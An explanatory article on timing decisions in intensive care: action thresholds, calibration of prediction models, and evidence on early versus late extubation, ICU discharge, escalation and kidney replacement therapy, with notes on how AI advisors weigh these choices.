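# Act Now or Wait: How AI Advisors Should Handle Timing Decisions Under Uncertainty

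## What a timing decision is and what an AI advisor contributes

A timing decision is a choice between acting now and waiting to decide again later. Hospital staff constantly make timing decisions, such as whether a patient can leave intensive care, whether a breathing tube can come out, or whether someone on an ordinary ward needs closer attention. If they wait, they face the same decision again a few hours later or the next morning. Software now advises on many of these decisions. Some of it calculates a risk, and some gives advice in ordinary language to clinicians or to people at home.

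*AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative case, a 66-year-old man on a mechanical ventilator in intensive care. He has passed a spontaneous breathing trial, which tests whether he can breathe with little or no help from the ventilator. Suppose his team must now choose between removing the tube today (extubation) and leaving it in and reassessing him tomorrow. If they remove it and he cannot manage, they may have to put it back, and patients who need reintubation die far more often than those who do not. If they leave it in and he was ready, he spends an unnecessary day at risk of pneumonia and weakened breathing muscles. *Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* (Burns, Bosma and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians as trading off the risks of going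 "too early" against those of going "too late".

### Waiting is also an action

Many medical choices come up only once. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of women about to have surgery for an ovarian tumour. A model estimates the chance that the tumour is malignant, and the surgeon chooses between an advanced operation and a conservative one, a choice that is final at least for that operation.

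If a team decides on Tuesday not to extubate a patient, it faces the decision again on Wednesday. By then the patient has spent another day on the ventilator, which is a downside of waiting, and the team has usually learned something, perhaps from a second breathing trial or the night's readings. The patient's condition may also have changed. An advisor that treats waiting as the neutral default ignores both the downside of the extra day and the information gained.

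The value of the information depends on the case. In *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) ask whether a clinician's next test is "worth waiting for", and note that a later test can improve the prediction without justifying the delay. The same problem arises in aviation. When an approaching aircraft's movements are uncertain, a collision-avoidance system may do best to hold back its instruction until it is clearer whether the pilot should climb or descend. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) states the condition more generally, finding that delay is the best policy when the alternatives are hard to tell apart and relatively little is lost by waiting.

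Reversibility also matters. Staff can put a breathing tube back, but doing so is very hard on the patient. Moving a patient from intensive care back to the ward is much easier. Waiting is reversible only if acting later would still work. This is true for the man on the ventilator as long as he stays stable, but when a ward patient's infection is getting worse, the treatment that would have worked this morning may not work tonight.

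### The action threshold

If the team had to decide once and for all, rather than repeatedly, it could use a standard rule. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) traces this rule to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 work on the "therapeutic threshold". In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) derive it from two expected costs.

Let p be the probability that action is needed. Let C_FP be the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of failing to act when action was needed (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake only when action was not needed, which has probability 1 − p, and holding back is a mistake only when it was needed:

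Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP, and expected cost of holding back = p × C_FN

These are equal at p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Acting has the lower expected harm when the probability that action is needed is above the action threshold, p*. The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, which is the harm of failing to act when action was needed divided by the harm of acting when it was not. If the two harms are equal, the cost ratio is 1 and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold falls to 0.167 at a cost ratio of 5 and to 0.091 at a cost ratio of 10.

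A threshold that low means accepting a lot of needless action. Van Calster and colleagues work out this trade-off for ovarian tumours, where specialists often recommend a threshold of 10%. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one a patient with cancer needs. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to treating a missed cancer as between 19 and 1.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary operation. Some of that spread is probably legitimate. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that no weighting of the harms is right for everyone, and that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ones.

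For the man on the ventilator, the asymmetry is reversed. The action is removing the tube, which is right if he can breathe without it. A failed extubation is presumably much worse than one unnecessary day of ventilation. If it is five times as bad, the cost ratio is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.833; if it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 0.909. Chen and colleagues' model gave him a 35.1% chance of success, which rose to 72.5% when they manually entered a set of better readings. Their display labels anything from 50% upwards as a high probability of success, but a team that extubated on the basis of that label would be treating the two mistakes as equally harmful. Even 72.5% is below both of the other thresholds, so under either one the team would leave the tube in.

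The formula has a large gap, though, because it treats "hold back" as final, when in practice the team will look at the patient again tomorrow. Foo and Chang add the missing choice, which is to accept the loss from waiting another stage and then decide using what that stage reveals. A patient can be above the one-shot threshold and still be better off waiting if an inexpensive test would catch most of the cases in which acting is a mistake. The option value of waiting is the expected gain from keeping this choice open, before subtracting the loss from the delay.

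### Calibration

How well a threshold works depends on the accuracy of the probabilities compared with it. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. For example, about 20% of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk should go on to have the event. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that someone divides every probability from the ovarian model by 100. The ranking of the women, and therefore the model's score on the usual measure of ranking, would not change, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

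The extubation model shows a less extreme version of this problem. Among the patients Chen and colleagues kept back for testing, only 23.1% of those the model classed as likely failures did fail. The rest went 48 hours without reintubation or mask ventilation. If that test used the display's 50% line as its cut-off, the model was not calibrated, because fewer than half of the patients below the line should have succeeded. The likely cause is that the developers added artificial failure cases to the training data, since only 7.3% of extubations in the hospital's records had failed. This is a common way to even up the numbers, but it tends to make the predicted risk of failure too high. The 66-year-old's chance of success may therefore have been considerably better than the predicted 35.1%, and nobody should compare that figure with 0.833 or any other threshold before checking it against real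 outcomes.

### Weaning, discharge and escalation

Weaning, the process of taking a patient off mechanical ventilation, takes up roughly 40% of the time patients spend on the ventilator, according to Burns and colleagues. It involves a series of timing decisions. Staff check, usually daily, whether the patient is ready for a spontaneous breathing trial, run the trial, and then decide whether to remove the breathing tube. In one large observational study they cite, 18.2% of patients failed their first trial, so many patients go through the sequence again.

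Discharge from intensive care is a similar timing decision. Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, studied medical intensive care units at the Cleveland Clinic, where physicians decided at 8:30 each morning who could leave, while a model recalculated each patient's probability of a safe discharge every hour. The model flagged patients about 5 hours before the physicians did with the threshold at 0.90, and about 9 hours before with it at 0.85. A lower threshold means an earlier discharge, with less certainty that it is safe. Patients who leave too soon may deteriorate and have to return, as *Readmissions to a Surgical Intensive Care Unit* notes. Patients who stay too long occupy beds that others need, so part of the harm from waiting falls on people outside the unit.

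In escalation decisions, acting means moving a patient to more urgent or more intensive care. Many hospitals use an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (Torvik, Nymo and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one such score in a Norwegian hospital. In 62% of the 264 unplanned transfers examined, the patient had scored five or more in the day before the move. But 18% of all adult ward admissions in a comparison year also reached five at some point. With a threshold of seven, these figures fell to 46% of transfers and 9% of admissions. Missing a deteriorating patient is usually worse than making an unnecessary check, which favors a low threshold, but not one so low that staff get too many alerts and stop responding.

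### Two kinds of advisor

A prediction model takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a risk, p. Chen and colleagues' model uses twelve items that the hospital already records, including age, oxygen levels and leg strength. Such a model provides only p, so someone still has to weigh the harms. In practice, whoever sets the cut-off on the screen has already done this, perhaps without realizing it.

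Language models give advice in words. Examples include ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, and Verily's Personal Health Assistant, which questions people about their symptoms and then recommends immediate care, non-urgent follow-up or self-care. Such a recommendation depends on how the harms are weighted, even if nobody stated the weighting. The user sees only the recommendation, not the probability or weighting behind it. Researchers can partly recover both by asking the model for its probabilities separately and working out which relative weighting of the harms best explains its choices.

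The fine-tuning study by Yamin and colleagues sets a stricter standard for language models. When a prompt leaves out one of the two costs, the model has no threshold to apply, so it should report the probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose. That is sensible for a hospital tool whose users can supply the missing cost, but less helpful to a person with chest pain at home. Their triage study also allows the model to use a clearly stated default that puts safety first.

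### Under-triage, over-triage and urgency

Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than it needs. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and go to the emergency department now. Each level in effect sets how long the patient may wait. In one case, a man with asthma had used his inhaler four times without relief. Physicians judged that he needed the emergency department, so advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours was under-triage. Telling a young man with a mild viral sore throat to see a doctor was over-triage.

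Developers and professional bodies generally tolerate much more over-triage than under-triage. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) set limits in advance for Verily's assistant of under 5% for under-triage of urgent cases, under 15% for under-triage of non-urgent cases and under 30% for over-triage. The American College of Surgeons' targets, cited in *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children, are under 5% for under-triage and under 35% for over-triage. Dividing 30 by 5 does not give the ratio of harms that Verily's limits imply, because the percentages refer to different groups of patients and the ratio also depends on how common emergencies are and how well the tool can identify them.

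Miscalibrated urgency is advice that is consistently more or less urgent than the evidence justifies, given the threshold for acting that the stated harms imply. One bad recommendation does not establish it, and neither does a high rate of over-triage. If failing to send in someone who needs care is 10 times as harmful as sending in someone who doesn't, an advisor working as intended will send in many people who turn out to be fine.

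Overall accuracy can hide such a lean. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small language models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that did not, were 0.65 and 0.64. But one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it most of the time, including in many cases where it should not have. Dong and colleagues then asked 44 models about everyday physical situations, such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, they could measure the tendency of 21 models well, and 18 of those were too reluctant to act. None of the questions was a medical timing decision, so the result does not show that medical advisors lean the same way.

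## Estimating the harm of removing a ventilator too early or too late

To set an action threshold for extubation, a team needs to know how harmful a failed extubation is compared with an unnecessary day on the ventilator. Failed extubations are easier to study because hospital staff know when they have put a breathing tube back, but nobody records which days a patient spent on the ventilator after becoming able to breathe alone.

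### From readiness to extubation

A patient is a candidate for weaning when the original illness is improving, blood pressure is stable on little or no medication, and the lungs need only moderate help. Burns and colleagues give typical limits, such as adequate blood oxygen while breathing less than 50% oxygen. The patient must also start breaths unprompted and be able to cough. Staff reduce sedation, then run a spontaneous breathing trial, usually for 30 to 120 minutes. They can use a T-piece, which supplies oxygen but no pressure, or pressure support, in which the ventilator adds a small push to each breath.

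A patient who passes a breathing trial still needs a check of the airway. The tube holds the airway open and lets staff suction out secretions, so a trial with the tube in place cannot show how the patient will manage without it. Jaber, Quintard and colleagues (2018), in *Risk factors and outcomes for airway failure versus non-airway failure*, followed 1,514 extubations in 26 intensive care units. In 157 cases the patient needed the tube again within 48 hours. Seventy of those patients, nearly half, could not keep the airway open and clear, a problem that a breathing trial is poorly suited to catch. Another 78 could not breathe well enough without the ventilator, and 9 had elements of both problems.

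Staff do not always follow the full sequence. *Weaning from mechanical ventilation in intensive care units across 50 countries* (Pham, Heunks and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of WEAN SAFE, the largest study of weaning. It enrolled 5,869 patients in 481 units who had spent at least two calendar days on a ventilator. For about a fifth of the patients who reached a first attempt to come off the ventilator, staff removed the tube without a breathing trial first.

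### The early error

Reintubation followed 10.4% of extubations in Jaber and colleagues' study. In WEAN SAFE, 13.7% of the 3,654 patients who had at least one extubation needed reintubation. Thille and Hernández (2025), in *How should spontaneous breathing trials be performed*, put the usual rate at 10–15%, and above 20% for patients who are over 65, have heart or lung disease, or have spent a long time on the ventilator. The rates vary partly because some researchers count only reintubations within 24 hours of extubation, while others count those within a week.

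Many reintubated patients die. In WEAN SAFE, 29.5% died in intensive care. Jaber and colleagues found mortality of 20% after airway failures and 22% after breathing failures, a little over three times the 6% after successful extubations. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 review of breathing support after extubation, gives a range of 20% to 50%. Burns and colleagues cite an eight- to tenfold increase in mortality, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures because, applied to the 6% baseline, it would mean that about half of reintubated patients die.

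It is unclear how many of those deaths are caused by the failed extubation, because patients who fail were already in worse health. Torrini, Gendreau and colleagues (2021) pooled 67 studies in *Prediction of extubation outcome in critically ill patients* and found that those who failed were on average 3.4 years older, had spent a day longer on the ventilator and had higher severity-of-illness scores. They also cite some evidence that failure worsens survival after allowing for severity.

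If reintubation itself kills, preventing it should save lives, and trials of preventive breathing support partly test this. Burns and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 36 randomized trials with 6,806 patients, in which high-flow nasal oxygen or mask ventilation after extubation prevented about 4 or 5 reintubations per 100 patients, compared with ordinary oxygen. Short-term mortality did not fall. But even if each prevented reintubation lowered a patient's risk of death by 15 percentage points, preventing 4 or 5 would save fewer than one life per 100 patients, and trials of this combined size would probably miss that. The result therefore leaves open whether extubation failure causes most of the excess deaths or few of them.

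### The late error

Pneumonia is the best-known harm of staying on the ventilator. Burns and colleagues describe its incidence as rising exponentially after the fifth day, with more complications and a trend towards more deaths. The timing decision turns on the harm of one more day, which depends on the daily risk of pneumonia, and this incidence doesn't directly measure that risk. The total share of patients who have had pneumonia rises with every day of ventilation, even if the daily risk is flat or falling.

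The second harm is muscle loss. When the ventilator does all the work of breathing, the diaphragm weakens quickly, which makes later weaning harder, so an unnecessary day on the ventilator can lead to more. Weaning too early can also harm the diaphragm, because a patient who breathes too hard against stiff lungs can injure both the lungs and the diaphragm.

Sedation adds to the delay. Patients often receive sedatives while the tube is in, and staff put off breathing trials for heavily sedated patients because they are poor candidates. In WEAN SAFE, patients under moderate or deep sedation on the day they first qualified for weaning were more likely to wait longer than a day for an attempt.

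Pham and colleagues counted patients as eligible once they needed less than 50% oxygen, modest ventilator pressure, little or no blood-pressure medication and no paralysing drugs. The median wait from that point to the first attempt to wean them was one day, but 22.4% of the patients who had an attempt waited five days or more. Longer waits and deep sedation at the first attempt were both associated with weaning failure, which meant dying before coming off the ventilator, leaving the unit still on it, or still needing it at day 90. The researchers left consciousness out of their criteria because staff can change how much sedative they give. Some of the measured delay therefore comes from patients whom no clinician would have extubated that day, and the researchers accept that other clinical reasons may explain some of the longest waits.

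More direct evidence shows that clinicians miss patients who are ready to come off the ventilator. Burns and colleagues describe how the PROMIZING trial put patients through a fixed series of tests during enrollment. Of the patients whose clinicians expected them to need the ventilator for at least another day, 95 (25%) turned out to be ready for extubation.

### Premature, opportune and delayed weaning in Peru

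Researchers in five intensive care units in Lima tried to measure both errors in the same group of patients. They followed 1,657 adults and worked out afterwards when each had first met six criteria covering blood pressure, heart rate, use of blood-pressure drugs, oxygen needs, ventilator pressure and alertness. They classed a patient's first breathing trial as premature if it came before that point, opportune if it came within the next 24 hours, and delayed if it came later. The 1,252 patients who had a trial fell into these groups as follows:

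| | Premature | Opportune | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 761 (60.8%) | 196 (15.7%) | 295 (23.6%) |
| Median days from intubation to first trial | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Ventilator-free days, compared with opportune | 2.2 fewer | – | 3.5 fewer |
| Days out of intensive care, compared with opportune | 2.2 fewer | – | 3.7 fewer |
| Odds of extubation failure, compared with opportune (95% interval) | 1.29 (0.86–1.93) | – | 1.53 (0.97–2.40) |

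Deaths within 90 days did not differ significantly between the groups. A patient appears to lose two to four days from either error, and more from late removal than from early removal.

The second row of the table gives reason for doubt, because the "premature" patients had their first trial a day later after intubation than the "opportune" ones. They were sicker, with 65% on blood-pressure drugs at the outset against 51%, and they took longer to meet the criteria. The "premature" label therefore reflects how ill they were as much as how hasty their doctors were. The delayed group had its first trial three days later than the opportune group and ended up with 3.5 fewer ventilator-free days. The wait itself could account for nearly all of that gap, which leaves little sign of further damage.

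### Why early and late patients are not comparable

The Lima figures show confounding by indication, in which the reason for a treatment decision also affects the outcome. Doctors extubate sicker patients later, and sicker patients do worse no matter when the tube comes out. In WEAN SAFE, frailty and severe illness were both associated with longer delays. Statistical adjustment helps only with factors the researchers recorded, so it misses anything a nurse noticed at the bedside but never wrote down.

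Immortal-time bias distorts comparisons when researchers group patients by what eventually happened to them. For example, a patient extubated on day five must have survived until then. Reep, Wils and Heunks (2025) explain this bias in *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care*.

Suppose two groups of 100 identical patients are all eligible today. One team plans to remove the tubes at the end of the first day, the other plans to wait five days, and the timing makes no difference. In each group, 4 patients die during the first day, another 6 die by the end of day five, and 9 die later. Mortality is 19% under both plans.

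Suppose a researcher has the hospital's records but not the plans, and compares patients by when the tube came out. The early group has 96 patients, of whom 15 die (15.6%). The late group has 90, of whom 9 die (10%). Waiting appears to save lives because the comparison leaves out the 10 patients who died while waiting. A second researcher notices this and puts everyone whose tube did not come out on day one into the late group. That group now has 104 patients and 23 deaths (22.1%), so early extubation appears to save lives. Reep and colleagues describe this second mistake as common.

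WEAN SAFE's finding about delay is subject to both biases. The analysis covered only patients who had at least one attempt to come off the ventilator, so it left out the 1,109 who died before any attempt. If some of those patients were eligible and waiting, leaving them out makes delay look safer than it was. Confounding by indication makes delay look more dangerous, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

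Randomly assigning the timing, as researchers have done for some other treatments, would remove both problems. The next best approach is target trial emulation, which imitates such a trial using existing records. Researchers start follow-up when each patient becomes eligible and assign a copy of the patient's record to every strategy. They drop a copy when the patient's actual treatment departs from its strategy, then reweight the remaining copies to compensate. This way, a death during the wait counts under every strategy the patient's treatment had matched up to that point.

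Reep, Wils and colleagues (2026), in *Switching from controlled to assisted ventilation based on oxygenation thresholds and PEEP*, applied this method to an earlier step, the switch from controlled ventilation, in which the machine drives every breath, to assisted ventilation, in which the patient starts each breath. Among 1,635 patients, waiting for a high blood-oxygen threshold instead of a low one delayed successful extubation by 2.3 days (95% interval 0.8 to 4.2). They found no difference in mortality. More than half of the patients who switched were back on controlled ventilation within 72 hours, so early errors are common, but they are much easier to undo than a failed extubation. The method still depends on having measured everything that influenced the doctors' timing.

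### What randomized trials add

Trials of weaning protocols show that usual care has tended to take patients off the ventilator late. Burns and colleagues describe one in which 300 patients had either a daily screen followed by a breathing trial or usual care. The median time on the ventilator was 4.5 days with the protocol and 6 without. In another, with 336 patients, adding a daily pause in sedation to the breathing trial saved 3.1 days. A Cochrane review found that protocols reduced time on the ventilator by 26% and time in intensive care by 11%, though the trials have not shown fewer deaths in hospital. Some trials found no benefit, possibly because usual care in those hospitals was already prompt.

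The choice of breathing trial also matters, because a harder test should catch more patients who would fail but hold back some who would have managed. Subirà, Hernández and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Pressure Support vs T-Piece Ventilation Strategies During Spontaneous Breathing Trials*, compared 30 minutes of pressure support with a more demanding two hours on a T-piece in 1,153 patients. They found that 82% of patients were successfully extubated after the easier test, compared with 74% after the harder one. Reintubation rates were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.9%, so the harder test apparently delayed patients without protecting them. The critical-care site EMCrit called the similar reintubation rates counterintuitive.

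Most of those patients were at low risk of failure. In *Spontaneous-Breathing Trials with Pressure-Support Ventilation or a T-Piece* (2022), Thille, Gacouin and colleagues repeated the comparison in high-risk patients and found reintubation rates of 14.9% with pressure support and 13.6% with the T-piece. The uncertainty interval for the difference runs from 3.1 points lower to 5.8 points higher with pressure support, so a meaningful increase is still possible. A network meta-analysis led by Burns (2024) found that successful extubation was about 6% more likely after pressure support than after a T-piece, which supports the general pattern.

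The newer trials are less encouraging about going further:

- *Frequency of Screening and Spontaneous Breathing Trial Techniques* (2024) tested whether checking patients more than once a day speeds things up. Overall it did not, and among patients who had pressure-support trials, more frequent checks lengthened the time to successful extubation.
- A 2024 trial led by Hernández combined earlier screening with an easier breathing trial. Burns and colleagues report that it raised reintubation. Thille and Hernández report that it didn't. An advisor should not lean on this trial until someone has resolved the disagreement.
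- *Spontaneous breathing trial with pressure support on positive end-expiratory pressure* (2024) compared an easier approach with a T-piece in 94 patients who were difficult to wean. There was no significant difference in time to successful extubation, and the sample was too small to rule out an important one.
- Currents' *Spontaneous Breathing Trials as Predictors of Extubation Outcomes in Neurocritical Care* (2026) describes 839 patients with brain injuries, in whom neither the type nor the length of the trial affected extubation failure. That analysis was observational.

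Researchers have also tested whether, after a patient passes the breathing trial, staff should remove the tube at once or first reconnect the ventilator for an hour's rest. *Characterization of weaning practices in intensive care units in Global South countries* (2026) describes two randomized trials. In one, the rest markedly reduced reintubation. The other found no overall benefit but did find one in patients who had spent more than 72 hours on the ventilator. *Effect of a short period of invasive mechanical ventilation* (2026), a meta-analysis, found only four such trials, with 1,071 patients in total. A much larger trial, with a target of 4,000 patients, started in February 2026, according to the trial-listing site Syfrah. If an hour's rest does prevent reintubations, patients would get that benefit for very little extra time on the ventilator.

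Longer ventilation does not always come with more deaths. *A specialist-led interprofessional weaning program to prevent weaning failure in high-risk patients* (2026) reports that patients in the program spent about 81 hours longer on the ventilator than a comparison group. Within 30 days, 18.2% of the program's patients and 24.2% of the comparison group had died, a difference that could be due to chance. Early deaths shorten ventilator time, but the gap was still 74 hours when the researchers counted patients who died as ventilated up to day 30.

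### A range for the ratio

One way to compare the two errors is to express both as an added risk of death. The result below is an unpublished estimate calculated from the studies above and two judgements.

By Jaber and colleagues' figures, mortality is 14 to 16 percentage points higher after a failed extubation than after a successful one. The first judgement is how much of this gap the failure causes. If it causes the whole gap, it raises mortality by about 15 points, but if it causes a third and the patients' existing illness explains the rest, it raises mortality by about 5.

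The harm of an extra day is the second, and it has much less data behind it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of ventilated patients develop pneumonia on a given day and that a tenth of those die from it. That adds 0.2 points. Muscle loss, sedation, discomfort and an occupied bed add more, and a total equivalent to between 0.5 and 1 point seems reasonable. Dividing one harm by the other gives the number of unnecessary ventilator days that are as bad as one failed extubation:

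| Added risk of death from a failed extubation | If a day is worth 0.5 points | If a day is worth 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 days | 5 days |
| 10 points | 20 days | 10 days |
| 15 points | 30 days | 15 days |

A defensible range for the ratio is therefore 5 to 30, with about 10 as a working value. WEAN SAFE gives the low end some support. Of the 349 reintubated patients who eventually came off the ventilator, 193 did so a week or more after their first attempt. They would have needed some of that time anyway, but this suggests that a failed extubation does as much harm as several days on the ventilator, even when the patient survives. The high end is less certain. The ratio could approach 100 if the eight- to tenfold increase in mortality were accurate and entirely causal, but it could fall below 5 if reintubation were mostly a marker of severe illness.

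The cost ratio is the inverse of these figures, 0.2 down to 0.03. The one-shot action threshold rises from 0.833 to 0.968 across the range, and is 0.909 at the working value of 10. For a patient with a 90% chance of success, the answer changes at a harm ratio of 9, so the decision depends on how the team weighs the two harms.

Clinicians extubate some patients whose chance of success is below the 0.909 threshold. About 10–15% of their extubations fail, so the average patient they extubate has an 85–90% chance of success, and some have less. Clinicians may consider a failed extubation less harmful than ten extra days on the ventilator. They may also have noticed that a patient with a weak cough today may well have one tomorrow, which the one-shot formula leaves out. If the extubation would fail on either day, waiting adds a day on the ventilator without preventing the failure.

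## Estimating the harm of early and late discharge and escalation

A patient on a ventilator bears most of the harm whether the breathing tube comes out too early or too late, but much of the harm of a late discharge falls on whoever needs the bed. The evidence is better for escalation, because researchers have randomized the timing of some treatments.

### Leaving intensive care too early

About 4% of patients who leave intensive care return to it during the same hospital stay, according to *Predictors of and hospital-level variation in intensive care unit readmissions in Japan*, which covers 552,545 patients in 401 hospitals. *The Rothman Index predicts unplanned readmissions to intensive care* found the same rate within 7 days among 5,261 patients at Mission Hospital. *Incidence, risk and impact of ICU readmission on patient outcomes* reports a higher rate, 5.7%, for four units in Kathmandu,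 and *ICU Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality Rates for Patients Discharged from the ICU* reports 10.6% among 1,190 patients.

Patients who return to intensive care are far more likely to die. At Mission Hospital, 18.9% of them died, compared with 2.2% of the others. *Readmissions to a Surgical Intensive Care Unit* gives 27.1% and 1.5%, and in the 1,190-patient study almost half of the readmitted patients died before leaving hospital. As with reintubation, it is unclear how much of the gap is caused by acting too early. The Mission Hospital researchers tried to allow for differences in health by pairing 181 readmitted patients with similar patients who had not returned, and the gap stayed at about 17 percentage points. But pairing, like other statistical adjustment, cannot account for differences that staff did not record.

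Many readmissions also have little to do with when the patient left. In Japan, only 21% of readmissions came within two days of leaving intensive care, while 33% came two weeks or more later. One more day in the unit would have prevented few of those later readmissions. In the 1,190-patient study, septic shock and acute respiratory failure caused more than 70% of readmissions. If an infection would have developed in the unit anyway, leaving early harmed the patient only by delaying diagnosis and treatment.

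However, counting readmissions misses some of the worst outcomes. In the same study, 192 patients died on the ward without returning to intensive care, more than the 126 who did return. Some of those deaths were probably expected, although the researchers had already excluded patients discharged for palliative care. Judging an advisor only on readmissions would count all 192 discharges as successes.

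Night-time discharges may come closer to showing the effect of leaving early, because units often move patients out at night when someone else needs the bed. In Kathmandu, 49 of the 168 readmitted patients had first left at night, and they were more likely to die after readmission than the others. But wards have fewer staff at night, so the higher mortality may be due to the hour of the move rather than to leaving early.

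### The harm of an extra day, and who bears it

Bartel, Chan and Kim (2014), in *Should Hospitals Keep Their Patients Longer?*, used a natural experiment, relying on differences in length of stay unrelated to how ill patients were. Columbia Business School's *One extra day hospital cuts readmission rates*, which summarizes an earlier draft, reports on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. One more day in hospital lowered the risk of death by 22% for patients with pneumonia and by 7% for those with a heart attack. These reductions are relative, so if 10 in 100 pneumonia patients would otherwise have died, the extra day would save about 2 of them. Bartel and colleagues conclude that, for society as a whole, the gain far exceeds the cost of the day.

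That estimate applies to stays of the usual length in those hospitals, and adding a day to an already long stay would presumably do less good. It already subtracts any deaths the extra day caused, for example through an infection caught on the ward, but it leaves out deconditioning, the loss of strength and balance from lying in bed, unless the patient dies of it. Because of deconditioning, an older person who walked into hospital may need help to walk out. Nobody can say how much of this harm an unnecessary day does unless staff record the day each patient became fit to leave.

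The harm to people waiting for a bed is harder still to see, because they do not appear in the discharged patient's records. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, suggest that patients with sepsis who need intensive care should get there within 6 hours, although the evidence is of low certainty. A full unit may be unable to manage that. The harm of an unnecessary day is therefore:

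Harm to the patient + (chance that someone is waiting × harm to that person)

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second part can matter. Suppose leaving intensive care too early raises a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, which assumes that the early discharge causes roughly half of the observed gap. Suppose also that an unnecessary day in intensive care harms the patient as much as a 0.1-point increase in that risk would, and that a day's delay harms the person waiting for the bed as much as a 2-point increase would.

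| | Unit has empty beds | Even chance that someone is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of an unnecessary day | 0.1 points | 0.1 + (0.5 × 2) = 1.1 points |
| Cost ratio | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Action threshold for discharge | 0.990 | 0.901 |

The average patient at Mission Hospital had a 96% chance of avoiding readmission within a week. On these numbers, he should stay if the unit has empty beds and leave if there is a 50% chance that someone is waiting for a bed, even though his health is the same in both cases. The thresholds of 0.90 and 0.85 in the Cleveland Clinic study would suit only a busy unit.

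Some clinicians will reasonably object that their duty is to the patient in front of them, and that view leads to the higher threshold. But a hospital that sets one threshold for all its patients is already deciding how to share beds among them. A discharge model needs the unit's occupancy as an input, or its developers should at least state what occupancy they assumed.

### Early and delayed kidney replacement

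A team can also escalate care without moving the patient, by starting a more intensive treatment. Kidney replacement therapy, which includes dialysis, uses a machine to filter the blood when the kidneys have failed. Doctors agree that it should start at once if potassium or acid in the blood reaches a dangerous level, or if excess fluid is filling the lungs. They disagree about patients whose kidneys are failing but who have none of these complications. Starting early might prevent the complications, but it requires putting a large catheter into a vein, which can cause infection, and the treatment can lower blood pressure. Some of these patients' kidneys would also have recovered without it.

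Bagshaw, Wald and colleagues (2020) report the largest trial, STARRT-AKI, which randomized 3,019 patients at 168 hospitals in 15 countries. Patients could join only if their doctor confirmed that they did not need treatment immediately and did not seem about to recover. In the accelerated group, treatment was to start within 12 hours. In the standard group, doctors were discouraged from starting treatment until a dangerous complication appeared or the kidney injury had lasted 72 hours, but they could start sooner if they thought waiting was no longer in the patient's interest.

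*Initiation Strategies for Renal-Replacement Therapy in the Intensive Care Unit* (2016) describes the AKIKI trial, which randomized 620 patients in 31 French intensive care units. All had the most severe stage of acute kidney injury and needed a ventilator, drugs to support their blood pressure, or both. The early group was to start the therapy within 6 hours. The delayed group started only after a dangerous complication, a very high level of urea (a waste product) in the blood, or more than 72 hours with little or no urine.

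A third trial, IDEAL-ICU, compared starting renal-replacement therapy within 12 hours with delaying it for 48 hours in patients with septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. The critical-care review site The Bottom Line summarizes the trial in *Timing of Renal-Replacement Therapy in Patients with Acute Kidney Injury and Sepsis*.

| | STARRT-AKI | AKIKI | IDEAL-ICU |
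|---|---|---|---|
| Patients randomized | 3,019 | 620 | 488 |
| Median time to treatment, early group | 6 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Median time to treatment, delayed group | 31 hours | 57 hours | 52 hours |
| Deaths, early group | 43.9% at 90 days | 48.5% at 60 days | 58% at 90 days |
| Deaths, delayed group | 43.7% at 90 days | 49.7% at 60 days | 54% at 90 days |
| Delayed group never treated | 38% | 49% | 38% |

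None of the differences in deaths was statistically significant. The last row is the most useful for estimating the value of waiting, because it comes close to directly measuring how much treatment waiting can avoid. Almost everyone in the early groups had the treatment, and 38% to 49% of similar patients who waited never did.

Some of those patients avoided treatment only because they died first. In IDEAL-ICU's delayed group, 29% recovered their kidney function and 8% died before treatment began. The Bottom Line's *AKIKI* reports that 37.1% of the never-treated patients in that trial had died by day 60, so about 95 of the 308 patients in the delayed group, or 31%, were alive and had never needed treatment. A fair estimate is that waiting spares about three patients in ten from treatment.

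The figure could also be too low. In STARRT-AKI, a third of the treated patients in the standard group started without meeting any of the trial's criteria, and some of them might have recovered if their doctors had waited longer.

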